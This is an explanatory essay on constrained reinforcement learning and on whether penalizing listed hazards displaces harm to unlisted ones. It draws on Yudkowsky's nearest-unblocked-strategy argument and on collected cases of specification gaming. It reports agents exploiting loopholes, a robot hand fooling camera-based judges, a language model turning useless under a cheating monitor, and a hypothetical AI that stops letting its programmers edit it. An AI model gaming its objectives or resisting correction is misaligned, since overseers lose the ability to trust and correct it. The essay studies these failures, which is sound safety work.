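# Whether penalizing listed hazards makes AI agents generally cautious or shifts harm elsewhere

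## Penalties for listed hazards and what they might do to other harms

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in a real or simulated environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Damage the agent causes affects training only if it lowers the reward, so designers often list hazards, such as collisions or broken objects, and penalize the agent for each one.

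No list covers every harm that people care about. Penalizing the listed harms may increase the unlisted ones, because an agent blocked from one strategy may take the nearest unblocked one. But if harms are correlated, caution about the listed harms could spread and reduce the unlisted ones too.

### Return, cost and budget

A hypothetical office delivery robot shows the difference between listed and unlisted harms. It wheels parcels on trolleys from a mail room to people's desks, earning 1 point per delivery and losing a little for battery use. The quickest way to most desks runs past a row of vases, and the robot breaks some of them. The designer has named broken vases as a harm and subtracts points for each one in training, so they are a listed harm. The robot also leaves trolleys across fire exits. People care about blocked exits, but nobody thought to penalize them, so they are an unlisted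 harm.

The robot's behavior follows from its policy. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a widely used suite of simulated safety tasks, define a policy π as a probability distribution: π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. For the robot, a state is roughly where it stands and what its sensors read, and an action is a turn, a move or the release of a trolley. The task return is the total reward that the agent earns for its job, before any penalty. Offices change from day to day and policies involve chance, so designers work with the expected task return, written J_R(π), which is the average over many shifts. (Many versions also discount later rewards, which changes nothing here.)

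The cost works in the same way. Each listed event adds to a running total, and J_C(π) is the expected total per shift. The constrained problem is then:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the budget, which a human chooses. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers adopt this formulation as their standard. It allows several costs, each with its own budget, and a policy must stay within all of them. In their own experiments, they combined all hazards into a single cost, which was 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a newer and much faster set of benchmark tasks, used a budget of 25 per episode and called a policy safe when its average cost stayed below that.

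A budget of this kind limits only the average. Suppose the owners allow an average of 2 broken vases per shift. A robot that breaks 2 every shift meets the budget, and so does one that breaks 20 in one shift out of ten and none in the others. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a planner can satisfy an expected-cost budget while permitting a small set of severe violations. To guarantee that every run stays within a limit, researchers need to constrain the cost of each run separately. A cap on the probability of a violation is not enough, because some runs may still contain one.

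### The penalty weight

Most training methods cannot search directly for the best policy within a budget. They turn the budget into a price. The price is the penalty weight, written λ, which sets how much return the agent loses per unit of listed harm, and the problem becomes:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

When the bracket is expanded, the last term is λd, which doesn't depend on the policy. For any given λ, the agent is therefore maximizing return minus λ times cost, which ordinary reinforcement learning can do. The algorithm in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) trains on the altered reward R − λC at every step and updates λ in parallel. If the agent exceeds the budget, λ grows, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a stronger penalty for unsafe behavior. If the agent is under the budget, λ shrinks until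 it reaches zero.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the suite built by Ray and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. With a collision budget, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can check beforehand which fixed fine will produce a desired level of safety. A fine that is too small leaves unsafe behavior in place, and one that is too severe may keep the agent from learning anything.

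In a made-up example, the robot breaks 0.20 vases per delivery on the quick route. A longer route past the kitchen cuts that to 0.02, but the extra battery charge lowers the score by 0.09 points per delivery. The quick route scores 1 − 0.20λ and the longer one scores 0.91 − 0.02λ, so the longer route scores higher once λ exceeds 0.5. With a budget of 2 broken vases per 100 deliveries, training starts at λ = 0, where the robot breaks 20 per 100 deliveries. Training then raises λ, and breakages fall to 2 when λ passes 0.5.

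Sometimes the budget has no effect. In the easiest versions of two CRAX tasks, one in which a simulated humanoid has to keep low and one in which a walker has to avoid stepping on marked zones, Tomilin and colleagues found that even the agent trained with no penalty ended within the budget. In such a case the agent meets the budget without λ, so comparing penalized and unpenalized agents does not test what penalties do to other harms.

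### What the cost leaves out

U(π) is the expected unlisted harm, here the number of blocked exits per shift. The constrained problem does not include U, so two policies that make the same deliveries, use the same battery power and break the same vases get the same score, even if one of them blocks every exit. Raising λ does not change this. The penalty can affect U only indirectly, through other changes in the robot's behavior when it stops breaking vases.

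An agent can be penalized for a harm only if someone has listed it and something detects it when it happens. If an owner lists blocked fire exits but has no sensor at the doors, the agent gets no penalty for blocking them. In other cases, the agent's sensors detect an object, but nobody has attached a penalty to it.

The standard benchmarks include an example of unlisted harm. In the first constrained level of Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, a robot drives to a series of targets on a floor with eight hazard zones and one vase. Sixteen of the robot's 48 sensor readings are for vases. Entering a hazard zone has a cost, but the documentation lists the constraint on the vase as "nothing". The next level has ten vases, and touching or moving them does have a cost. The objects and sensors are the same, but a designer's setting moves the harm from unlisted to listed. The original suite had the same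 arrangement. Ray and colleagues measured return, summed cost and average cost over training for that suite, and none of these measures counts a hit on the first level's vase. CRAX has a similar gap in its task of pushing a block to a target, where only contact between the agent and the hazards has a cost and the block passes through hazards freely.

These omissions are deliberate and harmless in a simulator, but lists of real-world hazards are normally incomplete. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, describe a robot that has to move a box without breaking a vase, scratching the furniture or bumping into people, and they call spelling out all such constraints "both labor-intensive and brittle". Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that hand-written specifications will omit some unsafe behaviors or accidentally encourage harmful ones. They reply that designers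 can learn cost functions from human data instead, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" stays useful whatever the agent is building. I expect both to improve a list, though neither gives any assurance that it is complete.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two easily confused faults. In a specification error, the hazard is missing from the cost, as the fire exits are. In cost underestimation, the designer has named the hazard but the system underestimates it, as when the robot's internal model expects a vase to survive a knock that breaks it. Better prediction fixes underestimation but not a specification error. From several studies of penalized agents, they conclude that meeting a cost condition does not prove that the specification "expressed every relevant harm".

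### Four possible outcomes

If the owners penalize the robot for breaking vases, there are four possible outcomes for unlisted harms such as blocked exits. Under general caution, unlisted harm per completed task falls, and under displacement it rises. Under narrow compliance, listed harm falls and unlisted harm per completed task stays the same. Under inaction, the robot reduces its harms only by doing less of the task.

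To tell them apart, an evaluator trains a second robot on the same job without the penalty, counts deliveries, broken vases and blocked exits for both robots, and compares their blocked exits per delivery. The figures below are invented, and each row is one shift.

| Robot | Deliveries | Broken vases | Blocked exits | Blocked exits per 100 deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
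| Penalty, general caution | 100 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Penalty, narrow compliance | 100 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty, displacement | 100 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Penalty, inaction | 40 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

The cautious robot and the inactive robot both block 4 exits, so they improved equally by that count. But the inactive robot still blocks exits and breaks vases as often per delivery as the unpenalized one, with 20 vases broken per 100 deliveries. It would have met a budget of 8 vases per shift without driving any differently, because the budget limits the total per shift, not the number per delivery.

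A penalty can also reduce output and displace harm at the same time, and these mixed cases are the most likely to mislead. Suppose an unpenalized robot blocks 10 exits in 100 deliveries, while a penalized robot makes 40 deliveries, breaks 1 vase and blocks 6 exits. The penalized robot blocks fewer exits in total but 15 per 100 deliveries instead of 10, so this is displacement, hidden by the drop in output. If a robot makes no deliveries, there is no rate to compare, and the evaluator can only report that it stopped working. A robot that skips awkward deliveries, such as those to desks beside a fire exit, will also show a lower rate because its remaining work is easier. Giving both robots the same orders and comparing them on the orders that both complete removes most of this problem.

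Penalties reduce output often enough that the denominator matters in practice. Across the 18 constrained tasks that Ray and colleagues ran in 2019, a standard algorithm with an adaptive λ ended with 0.24 of the return of its unpenalized counterpart and had 0.245 of its cost rate. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the cost rate is averaged over all of training and the return is measured at the end, but a return that low makes inaction a plausible explanation for the lower cost. The pattern persisted in CRAX, where the same type of agent stayed within budget in 96 percent of cases, more than any of its rivals, but had the highest return among safe agents in only 2 of 24. Tightening its budget from 25 to 15 lowered its return by more than loosening the budget from 25 to 35 raised it. However, agents can avoid listed hazards with a much smaller loss of return. Tomilin and colleagues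 also tested a method that has no penalty weight and instead alternates between training steps that raise return and steps that cut cost. In one episode that they plot, this agent went around most of the hazards and still reached 31 targets, against 33 for an agent trained to ignore cost.

These studies already include the unpenalized agent needed for the comparison, but they don't count any harm that the penalty doesn't cover. Leike and colleagues show one way to do this, using a performance function that scores the agent but stays hidden from it during training. In one of their small grid environments, the agent receives 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The hidden function also deducts 5 if the agent leaves a box stuck beside a wall, or 10 if it leaves the box in a corner. Counting blocked exits would serve the same purpose for the delivery robot, provided the count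 is never used in training, since that would make blocked exits a listed harm.

Leike and colleagues combine task performance and harm into one score, and they point out that an agent that does nothing can therefore score below one that reaches the goal unsafely. A combined score suits their purpose, but sorting robots into the four outcomes requires separate counts of deliveries and blocked exits. If we subtracted blocked exits from deliveries for each robot in the table, the displacing robot would score 82 and the inactive one 36.

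An evaluator also needs far more than 100 deliveries per robot. If each delivery is an independent trial that blocks at most one exit, the gap between 4 blocked exits and 10 is only about 1.7 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 deliveries per robot, the same rates would differ by more than 5 standard errors. The evaluator also needs more than one trained robot of each kind, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers, or seeds, can yield quite different policies. Tomilin and colleagues measured this variation in return and listed cost. The 95 percent confidence interval was about ±90 percent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 percent with three and ±22 percent with five. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from twenty because the first three runs happened to agree.

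## The argument that a blocked agent takes the nearest unblocked strategy

The main argument that penalizing listed hazards shifts harm elsewhere comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. Suppose a system ranks a strategy X highest and its designers object to X. They add a penalty P that they think covers everything objectionable about X. The system then moves to the best remaining strategy, which may be X′, the strategy most like X that doesn't trigger P.

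X′ tends to resemble X because whatever made X score well is often present in similar strategies. Suppose the delivery robot's owners add blocked fire exits to the listed hazards, and a floor sensor subtracts half a point whenever the robot leaves a trolley within 1 meter of an exit door. The robot used to leave trolleys right at the door, which saved 0.05 points of battery per delivery compared with returning them to the storage bay. A trolley left 1.1 meters away saves 0.049 points and triggers no penalty, so training settles on that spot. The sensor now records no blocked exits and the robot loses only 0.001 points per delivery, but the trolley is still in the way of anyone fleeing a fire.

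For this to happen, the new spot has to keep most of the saving and still cause the harm. Breaking a vase gains the robot nothing in itself, so if it can steer 20 centimeters wider and still take the short route past the vases, its nearest unblocked strategy is one that its owners would welcome. The next-best strategy may also be nothing like X. If the robot could save 0.0495 points by leaving trolleys in a lift lobby at the far end of the floor, it would use the lobby. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he claims only that the next-best strategy may be very similar.

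### The happiness example

Yudkowsky's example is an AI with the goal of human happiness, which its programmers have defined as a property of brain states. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers give it more computing power, which lets it consider more plans, including giving people heroin. They notice in time and add a penalty for doing so of 100 utilons, the units of its score. As the AI becomes smarter, new plans keep scoring highest.

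| Highest-scoring plan | What the programmers do |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | Penalize the AI for giving humans heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Penalize it for each drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| Research a happiness drug that isn't on the list | Penalize it for forcing any psychoactive drug on humans |
| Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | Extend the penalty to machines in general |
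| Pay humans to give people heroin | Extend it to anyone who gives such drugs to people against their will |
| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | Penalize AIs for persuading humans to use drugs |
| Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates | Nothing, because they can no longer edit the AI |

Yudkowsky assumes that the programmers see every plan before the AI acts on it, and that until the last row the AI neither deceives them nor resists their edits. The programmers also broaden their rules as they go, from one drug to a list, then to a category, and then to anyone who administers it. Because the broadest rule counts forced drugging by anyone, the AI could raise its score by closing psychiatric hospitals, so the programmers have to patch the rule to protect at least the better parts of those hospitals.

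In round i, the AI's goal is a utility function U_i, which gives each outcome a score. The programmers reject X_i, the best attainable plan under U_i, and add a penalty P_i to form U_{i+1}. The AI then settles on a plan that seems acceptable. When new options appear, the best plan becomes X_{i+1}, which differs from X_i by just enough to escape P_i.

After the sixth patch the AI behaves acceptably and goes back to the landladies' garbage, so an evaluator who tested it then could easily conclude that the penalties had worked. In the story, the AI comes up with its next bad plan as its abilities grow, but a new tool or a change to the building could also widen the options of an unchanged robot.

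### Three premises

Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur under three conditions:

1. The system is searching. It chooses actions for their consequences, or some other search is under way, so that when X is blocked the search may come upon a similar X′ that meets the same criterion.
2. The domain is rich. X has too many relevant neighbors, in too complicated an arrangement, for the designers to be sure that they have described them all.
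3. The designers cannot give the system an exact definition of what is valuable in the domain.

He uses two games to show where the argument no longer applies. Suppose a designer forbids a tic-tac-toe agent to play in the center. The board has only nine squares, so the designer can check that no other square works almost like the center while falling outside the definition of "center". A single prohibition is enough because the domain isn't rich.

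Chess is far too complicated for that kind of check, but a chess program has an exact definition of which final positions count as a win, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches to tell it what good play is. Yudkowsky adds a case in which patching would fail even in chess. Suppose a very early program keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbade that move, the program might well throw the queen onto the left edge, because the underlying reason would still be there.

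Yudkowsky also argues from human behavior that when a law bans a profitable practice, people who expect no punishment for following only the letter of the law very often switch to a practice just outside the ban. He gives no figures for this and concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms.

### Whether a trained agent searches

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, bears on the first premise. It argues that, contrary to a common assumption, reinforcement learning does not normally produce agents that seek reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would take the reward and go without the pizza. Turner thinks reward shapes the computations in an agent's network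 during training, and that the trained agent need not be disposed to seek reward.

This matters for rules added after training. Suppose the robot has learned to leave trolleys beside exit doors, and the owners then put barriers around the doors. On Turner's account, the robot won't necessarily work out the next-best place. It might push against the barrier, or drop the trolley wherever it stops.

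The objection has much less force when the penalty is part of training, because Yudkowsky's premise also covers "some other search", and training is one. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022), a conference paper on when optimizing an imperfect measure can make behavior worse, likewise defines optimizing as running a search process that yields a sequence of candidate policies, whether or not it reaches the best one. One example is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps toward a better score. The essay *Two notions of a goal* separates this kind of optimization from the choice of actions. After training ends, only the choice of actions continues, but in an agent that keeps learning, both happen at the same time.

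A robot with no interest in reward can therefore still learn to leave trolleys 1.1 meters from the door. Suppose the owners add the penalty and resume training. The robot's behavior varies a little, so it leaves trolleys 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 meters from the door. The first two distances now score badly, so training makes them rarer, while the third scores well and becomes more common. Neither the robot nor anyone else has to look for the edge of the sensor's range. Training may favor strategies close to the penalized one, because a robot that usually leaves trolleys beside doors will try neighboring spots more often than distant ones. But if the robot never leaves a trolley just beyond the sensor's range, training cannot reinforce the habit.

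A search can also find a loophole with no agent involved. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 firsthand accounts of surprising behavior by machine-learning systems. In one, two researchers ran an evolutionary search for a circuit that would oscillate steadily at 25 kilohertz, but withheld capacitors, the parts that usually set the timing. The search produced a circuit that scored near-perfectly but did not oscillate stably. It used the tracks of its circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The circuit had no goals, and the process that selected it only compared scores.

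In a note added to his essay in 2023, Turner also specified that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network toward actions that earned reward and do not build a model of the world to plan with. An agent that compares possible plans before it acts, like the planners that Wang and colleagues discuss, is literally searching, so Yudkowsky's first premise applies to it directly.

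### How many neighbors a task has

The number of patches a designer needs depends partly on how many strategies the robot has. If each patch permanently removes one strategy, the designer needs one for every harmful strategy with a higher return than the best harmless one. Suppose the robot can leave trolleys in only 12 places, and three harmful places have higher returns than the storage bay. Then three patches are enough. If it can leave them anywhere on the floor, patching one point at a time never ends, but a single wider rule, such as one against leaving trolleys within 3 meters of a door, may cover all the harmful points with higher returns than the storage bay.

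In many tasks, a few patches may be enough. Dharna and colleagues include several cases in which researchers reported that one fix was enough. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp objects, and people judged its success from a single camera view. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges estimate depth and reported that this solved the problem. Another agent, trained to explore a Pokémon game, earned reward for seeing new screens and got stuck watching animated water and flowers. When its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent moved on and explored the rest of the map.

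The most telling case involved a real tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. Researchers trained a controller that kept the plasma stable, but it used coils intended for another purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. When they removed those coils from the controller's options and trained it again, the new controller kept the plasma stable without the strain.

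Yudkowsky believes that almost all real-world domains are rich. This premise depends heavily on how much the system can do, as well as on how complicated its surroundings are. A fusion reactor is surely complicated enough to qualify, but its controller could act only through a short list of coils, which the designers could go through one by one. Even a short list of controls doesn't rule out unexpected strategies. The search that produced the radio circuit could only set switches between components on a board, yet the resulting circuit still used the radio waves in the room.

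### Whether a rough concept of harm would do

Designers cannot define harm exactly, but a rough concept of it may be enough. Although a rule against leaving anything where it would slow people's escape is vague, it covers both a trolley 1.1 meters from the door and one in a stairwell. A rough concept fails only if it misses a harmful strategy that the agent ranks above the best harmless one.

Yudkowsky answers that such concepts look simpler than they are. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the molecular boundary between poisonous and harmless substances is extremely complicated. In the same way, "do X, but not some weird, low-value version of X" feels like an easy instruction, but to follow it everywhere a system would need to grasp nearly everything that people care about, and a set of labeled examples is unlikely to convey that. He accepts that a system with a complete grasp of human values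 would need only the one instruction. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the concept a system must grasp for the instruction to work. The premise would be much weaker if agents could infer a general rule from a few patches.

A search for the best strategy tends to find the cases where a rough concept of harm is wrong. Suppose that 1,000 harmful strategies outrank the best harmless one, and that the concept recognizes 99 percent of them. A thorough search will end on one of the ten the concept misses, so the concept fails completely despite being 99 percent accurate. A search that tries only 20 of the 1,000 at random would find at least one of the ten about 18 percent of the time.

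Something like this happened in Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers first scored each prompt with a classifier that estimated how likely the answer was to be unsafe. The search found some prompts that worked, but the collection filled with useless ones so strange that the classifier labeled safe answers as unsafe. The researchers then switched to a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Its concept of an unsafe answer was still far from exact, but it was harder to fool.

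### New loopholes after a fix

An early real case of loopholes and repeated rule changes involves Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program designed fleets for a tournament of the space wargame *Traveller*. Each entrant spent a trillion credits on warships, under more than 100 pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 parameters with about 10 values each, which allowed around 10^50 possible designs, and a fleet could contain up to 100 distinct ships.

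Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko won the tournament with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. One was a tiny ship that no reasonable enemy fleet could hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line while the others withdrew, made repairs and started again. The organizers then changed the rules, including a ban on repairs that made the tiny ship nearly useless. Eurisko designed a new fleet for 1982 and won again by using loopholes that the new rules had opened.

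The two victories fit only part of Yudkowsky's argument. A new exploit did follow the fix, but most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armor, the opposite of the year before. Both fleets lacked large guns and followed a rule of thumb from 1981, that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The fix also created some of the new loopholes, a mechanism that the basic argument leaves out.

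Lenat describes a closer variant in a companion paper, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*. By his account, each fleet had to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders, and Eurisko's approach led him to use warships as the tenders. Damaged ships at the front then traded places with fresh ones from the rear. The organizers slowed these swaps, and one of the loopholes that followed was a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. Both tricks remove damaged ships from the line. The self-sinking ship is one of the most doubtful parts of the story, since at least one critic who compared the story with the published rules argues that ships could fire only on the enemy.

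It is also unclear how much Eurisko contributed. Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the 1981 win and the program with 40. He reviewed its runs after every 12 hours or so of computing, discarding rules he considered bad and rewarding those he liked. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a LessWrong discussion, suspects that Eurisko's share was smaller and that Lenat won by using it as a tool. The split is not crucial to Yudkowsky's argument, because the premise covers a search by a person and a program together. It matters more that Lenat was looking for loopholes. He aimed to win, and the designs harmed nobody, so the case shows how a search responds to a changed rule but little about harm.

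In a more recent example from Dharna and colleagues, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a space with movable walls, blocks and ramps. At first the space had no boundaries, so the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. After several rounds of the creative play the researchers had hoped for, the hiders learned to put ramps out of the seekers' reach by pushing them through the enclosing walls at a precise angle. The seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, because the simulator let agents apply force to themselves even when they were off the ground. The ramp trick somewhat resembles the original one, since both moved something outside the intended space where the seekers couldn't reach it, but surfing is a different kind of exploit.

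Another case in the collection, about agents that fight battles in *StarCraft II*, is weak evidence that a patch led to a new exploit, because the order of events is uncertain. Agents rewarded for damage let enemy shields recharge so they could damage the shields again. Other agents ran outside the area in which they had control, and the game's own software took over and fought for them. In one passage, Dharna and colleagues say the second exploit appeared after the researchers had patched the first. But according to a researcher's account elsewhere in the collection, it appeared in the first experiments without the extra rewards for damage.

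These cases don't establish how often a fix leads to a near variant. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts because they were surprising, and a fix that works is rarely surprising enough to send in. Nobody counted all the fixes the researchers made, including those that held, so we can't calculate a rate. Nor did anyone compare unlisted harm per completed task before and after a fix, which would identify displacement. The cases show that a search can find a new loophole after a fix, but the tokamak and the robot hand show that it doesn't always do so.

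### Listing what is permitted

In the comments below the Arbital entry, a reader whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul agrees with the basic argument but doubts that it describes a real danger. He thinks that a system built to maximize X, with bad solutions ruled out by improvised penalties, "looks totally doomed", and that reasonable people will not build one. Yudkowsky replies that their real disagreement may be about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space of options. Current practice partly supports Yudkowsky's concern, because constrained agents already maximize task return while being penalized for listed hazards, though their tasks are still small.

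Yudkowsky proposes that designers restrict an AI to conservative categories of strategies that they have actively permitted, instead of allowing everything they have not forbidden. The robot would leave trolleys only in six marked bays and drive only on approved routes. Any strategy that nobody thought of would then be forbidden by default. The designers would also have much less to check, since they would need to examine only the permitted options and not everything the robot could conceivably do.

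Permitting only approved routes makes the robot less useful. If those routes reach 80 of the 100 desks, the robot makes 80 deliveries, and inaction replaces some of the displacement that the owners feared. A permitted list also excludes good options that nobody listed. When the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game was a type that players learn to make only on the third or fourth line of the board, and AlphaGo made it on the fifth. A list of permitted moves drawn up by experts of the time would probably have excluded it. Go doesn't need such a list, because the rules define winning exactly and a surprising move does no harm. Dharna and colleagues note that people want AI systems to make discoveries that nobody could have specified in advance. A permitted list would reduce usefulness most in science and engineering, where harm is harder to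 define than losing a game.

For narrow tasks, an agent limited to permitted options can lose little capability. The tokamak researchers removed the unsuitable coils, and the controller still controlled the plasma with the short set of permitted ones. But permitted categories also need careful definitions. If the owners permit "any marked bay" and a later renovation puts a fire exit beside one of the bays, the robot can block the exit while using a permitted bay. Narrower categories allow fewer such mistakes but let the robot do less.

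An AI could also check new strategies with its users instead of ruling them out, which would recover some of the lost usefulness. Yudkowsky says his happiness example might end without disaster if the AI kept asking about each new kind of plan, did not deceive the programmers and let them edit its goal. He would not want to rely on all of those conditions holding, and would prefer that designers not start from a goal such as "maximize happiness" with a list of banned methods attached.

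## The argument that harms are correlated and caution spreads

Penalties may also prevent more harm than their designers intended. A delivery robot that breaks vases often bumps into people too, so whatever stops it from breaking vases might protect people as well. This argument assumes that listed and unlisted harms have a common source, and that training reduces the listed harm by changing that source. A penalty for breaking vases would protect everything in the robot's path if it made the robot drive gently, but would protect only the vases if the robot merely learned where they stand.

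### Common causes

Speed affects many harms at once. Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 meters per second and its brakes slow it by 1 meter per second every second. It needs about 1.1 meters to stop. If the vase penalty leads it to slow to 1 meter per second, it needs only 0.5 meters. It can then stop for a person who steps out of a doorway 0.8 meters ahead, although nobody listed collisions with people as a hazard.

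The benefit depends on how the robot avoids the vases. If it knows where they are, it can slow down only near them, or keep its speed and steer farther around them. Speed also doesn't affect where the robot leaves its trolleys, so a slow robot can block as many fire exits as a fast one.

Designers can penalize the cause directly. One of the five kinds of constraint in Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark penalizes the agent whenever it exceeds a speed limit, whatever is nearby. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) goes further and suggests discouraging an agent from getting into positions where it could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there.

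This potential for damage is hard to measure. One candidate measure is empowerment, roughly how precisely an agent's actions can control what happens next. It assigns only one bit to a button that cuts the power to a million houses, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent penalized for empowerment might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

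### Learned concepts

The robot could also learn a broader rule than the one its designers wrote, such as "do not damage things" instead of "do not touch vases". Its network turns camera images into internal features that drive its actions. When the robot loses points for breaking a vase, training adjusts the network so that the features present at the time lead to contact less often. If lamps and monitors share those features, perhaps because they are also tall and upright, the robot will tend to avoid them too. If the network has a feature for "breakable", the robot's caution could spread much further.

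Caution spreads to whatever the network treats as similar, which may not match what people consider harmful. A trolley blocking a fire exit and a broken vase are both harms, but they look nothing alike. In the Safety-Gymnasium task with one unpenalized vase, the agent has separate sensor readings for the vase and the hazard zones. A network penalized only for entering the zones therefore has little in its inputs that would lead it to avoid the vase.

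More capable agents may already have concepts such as cooperation and fairness. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggest that an agent must learn such concepts to be effective at a broad range of real-world tasks. If so, users could refer to them instead of teaching them from scratch. Language models are good candidates for having these concepts because they learn from human writing. But the paper also warns that agents may generalize differently from people and so solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways.

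Training can undo the spread of caution. Suppose the penalty covers only white vases, but the office also has blue ones. At first the robot may avoid both. But driving around a blue vase uses battery and breaking one brings no penalty, so further training teaches the robot to stop avoiding them. Its caution about blue vases is more likely to last if avoiding them uses no extra battery, or if it never meets one until training is over.

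*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* gives a reason to doubt that current agents learn very general concepts of harm. It reports that existing methods are hard to adapt when the costs change, for example because obstacles move over time. An agent with a general concept of an obstacle should adapt to such changes fairly easily. This is weak evidence, because the difficulty is in retraining and the comparison doesn't involve unlisted harms.

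### Lower activity

A penalty can also lower every harm at once by making the agent inactive, which shows up when harms are counted per delivery. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a training run in which a monitor penalized a language model for cheating, and the model ended up giving useless answers that scored zero on correctness and drew no penalty.

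A very broad penalty makes this more likely. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other technologies, pointed out that penalizing a robot for every impact on its surroundings could make it useless, because every action has some impact. The institute suggested an impact budget instead, which designers could reuse for tasks from cleaning to driving. But, as with the vase budget, a robot could stay within it by working less.

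An evaluator can tell the three mechanisms apart. Comparing the robots on the same deliveries shows whether the penalized robot did less damage only because it was less active. If the remaining improvement disappears when both robots drive at the same speed, speed was the common cause. If the penalized robot still avoids lamps at that speed, though it was never penalized for breaking one, it has probably learned something broader than a rule about vases.

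Amodei and colleagues proposed a similar experiment in a simulator. An agent would move a block through a course of vases and other obstacles, and researchers would check whether it learned to avoid obstacles that nobody had told it to avoid. They would rearrange the course randomly in every episode so that the agent could not memorize one safe path. The proposal was for agents with a general penalty on side effects, but the same course could test agents penalized only for breaking vases.

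### Three meanings of "correlated"

The claim that harms are correlated may mean three things. Harms can be correlated across situations, so that a robot blocks more exits on the days when it breaks more vases. They can be correlated across the behaviors an untrained agent tries, so that behaviors that break more vases also block more exits. Or they can be correlated across fully trained agents, so that an agent trained to break fewer vases also blocks fewer exits. General caution requires the third correlation, which can be absent even when the other two hold.

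In the invented figures below, all harms are per 100 deliveries.

| Comparison | Robot | Broken vases | Blocked exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across situations | Trained without a penalty, quiet days | 10 | 5 |
| Across situations | The same robot, busy days | 30 | 15 |
| Across untrained behaviors | Slightly erratic driving | 30 | 20 |
| Across untrained behaviors | Very erratic driving | 70 | 40 |
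| Across trained agents | Trained without a penalty, all days | 20 | 10 |
| Across trained agents | Trained with a vase penalty, all days | 2 | 18 |

On busy days, people crowd the corridors and the robot makes more mistakes of every kind. An untrained robot acts almost at random, so both harms come from clumsiness. The more erratic it is, the more vases it hits and the more trolleys it abandons in bad places. Clumsiness also reduces deliveries, so training removes most of it. The remaining harms are mainly those that save the robot battery, and the two harms no longer have to rise and fall together.

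The penalized robot takes the longer route past the kitchen, which has few vases. Suppose this route also passes most of the fire exits and is far from the storage bay. The robot now saves more battery than before by leaving trolleys by the exits, so it does this more often. An owner who had studied only the first four rows would have expected the vase penalty to reduce blocked exits.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies proxy rewards, which designers write down as stand-ins for what they want. It calls a reward a correlated proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. In the paper's traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars helped regulate traffic among human drivers. When the cars drove much as people do, higher average speed went with shorter commutes. After the researchers trained the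 cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and total commuting time was longer than under the base policy.

The same pattern appeared in their simulations of pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback. They use a single base policy, so its correlation is closest to the correlation across situations. Their true reward combines everything the designers want, so the experiments show that a correlation can fail under training but not that a penalty displaces harm.

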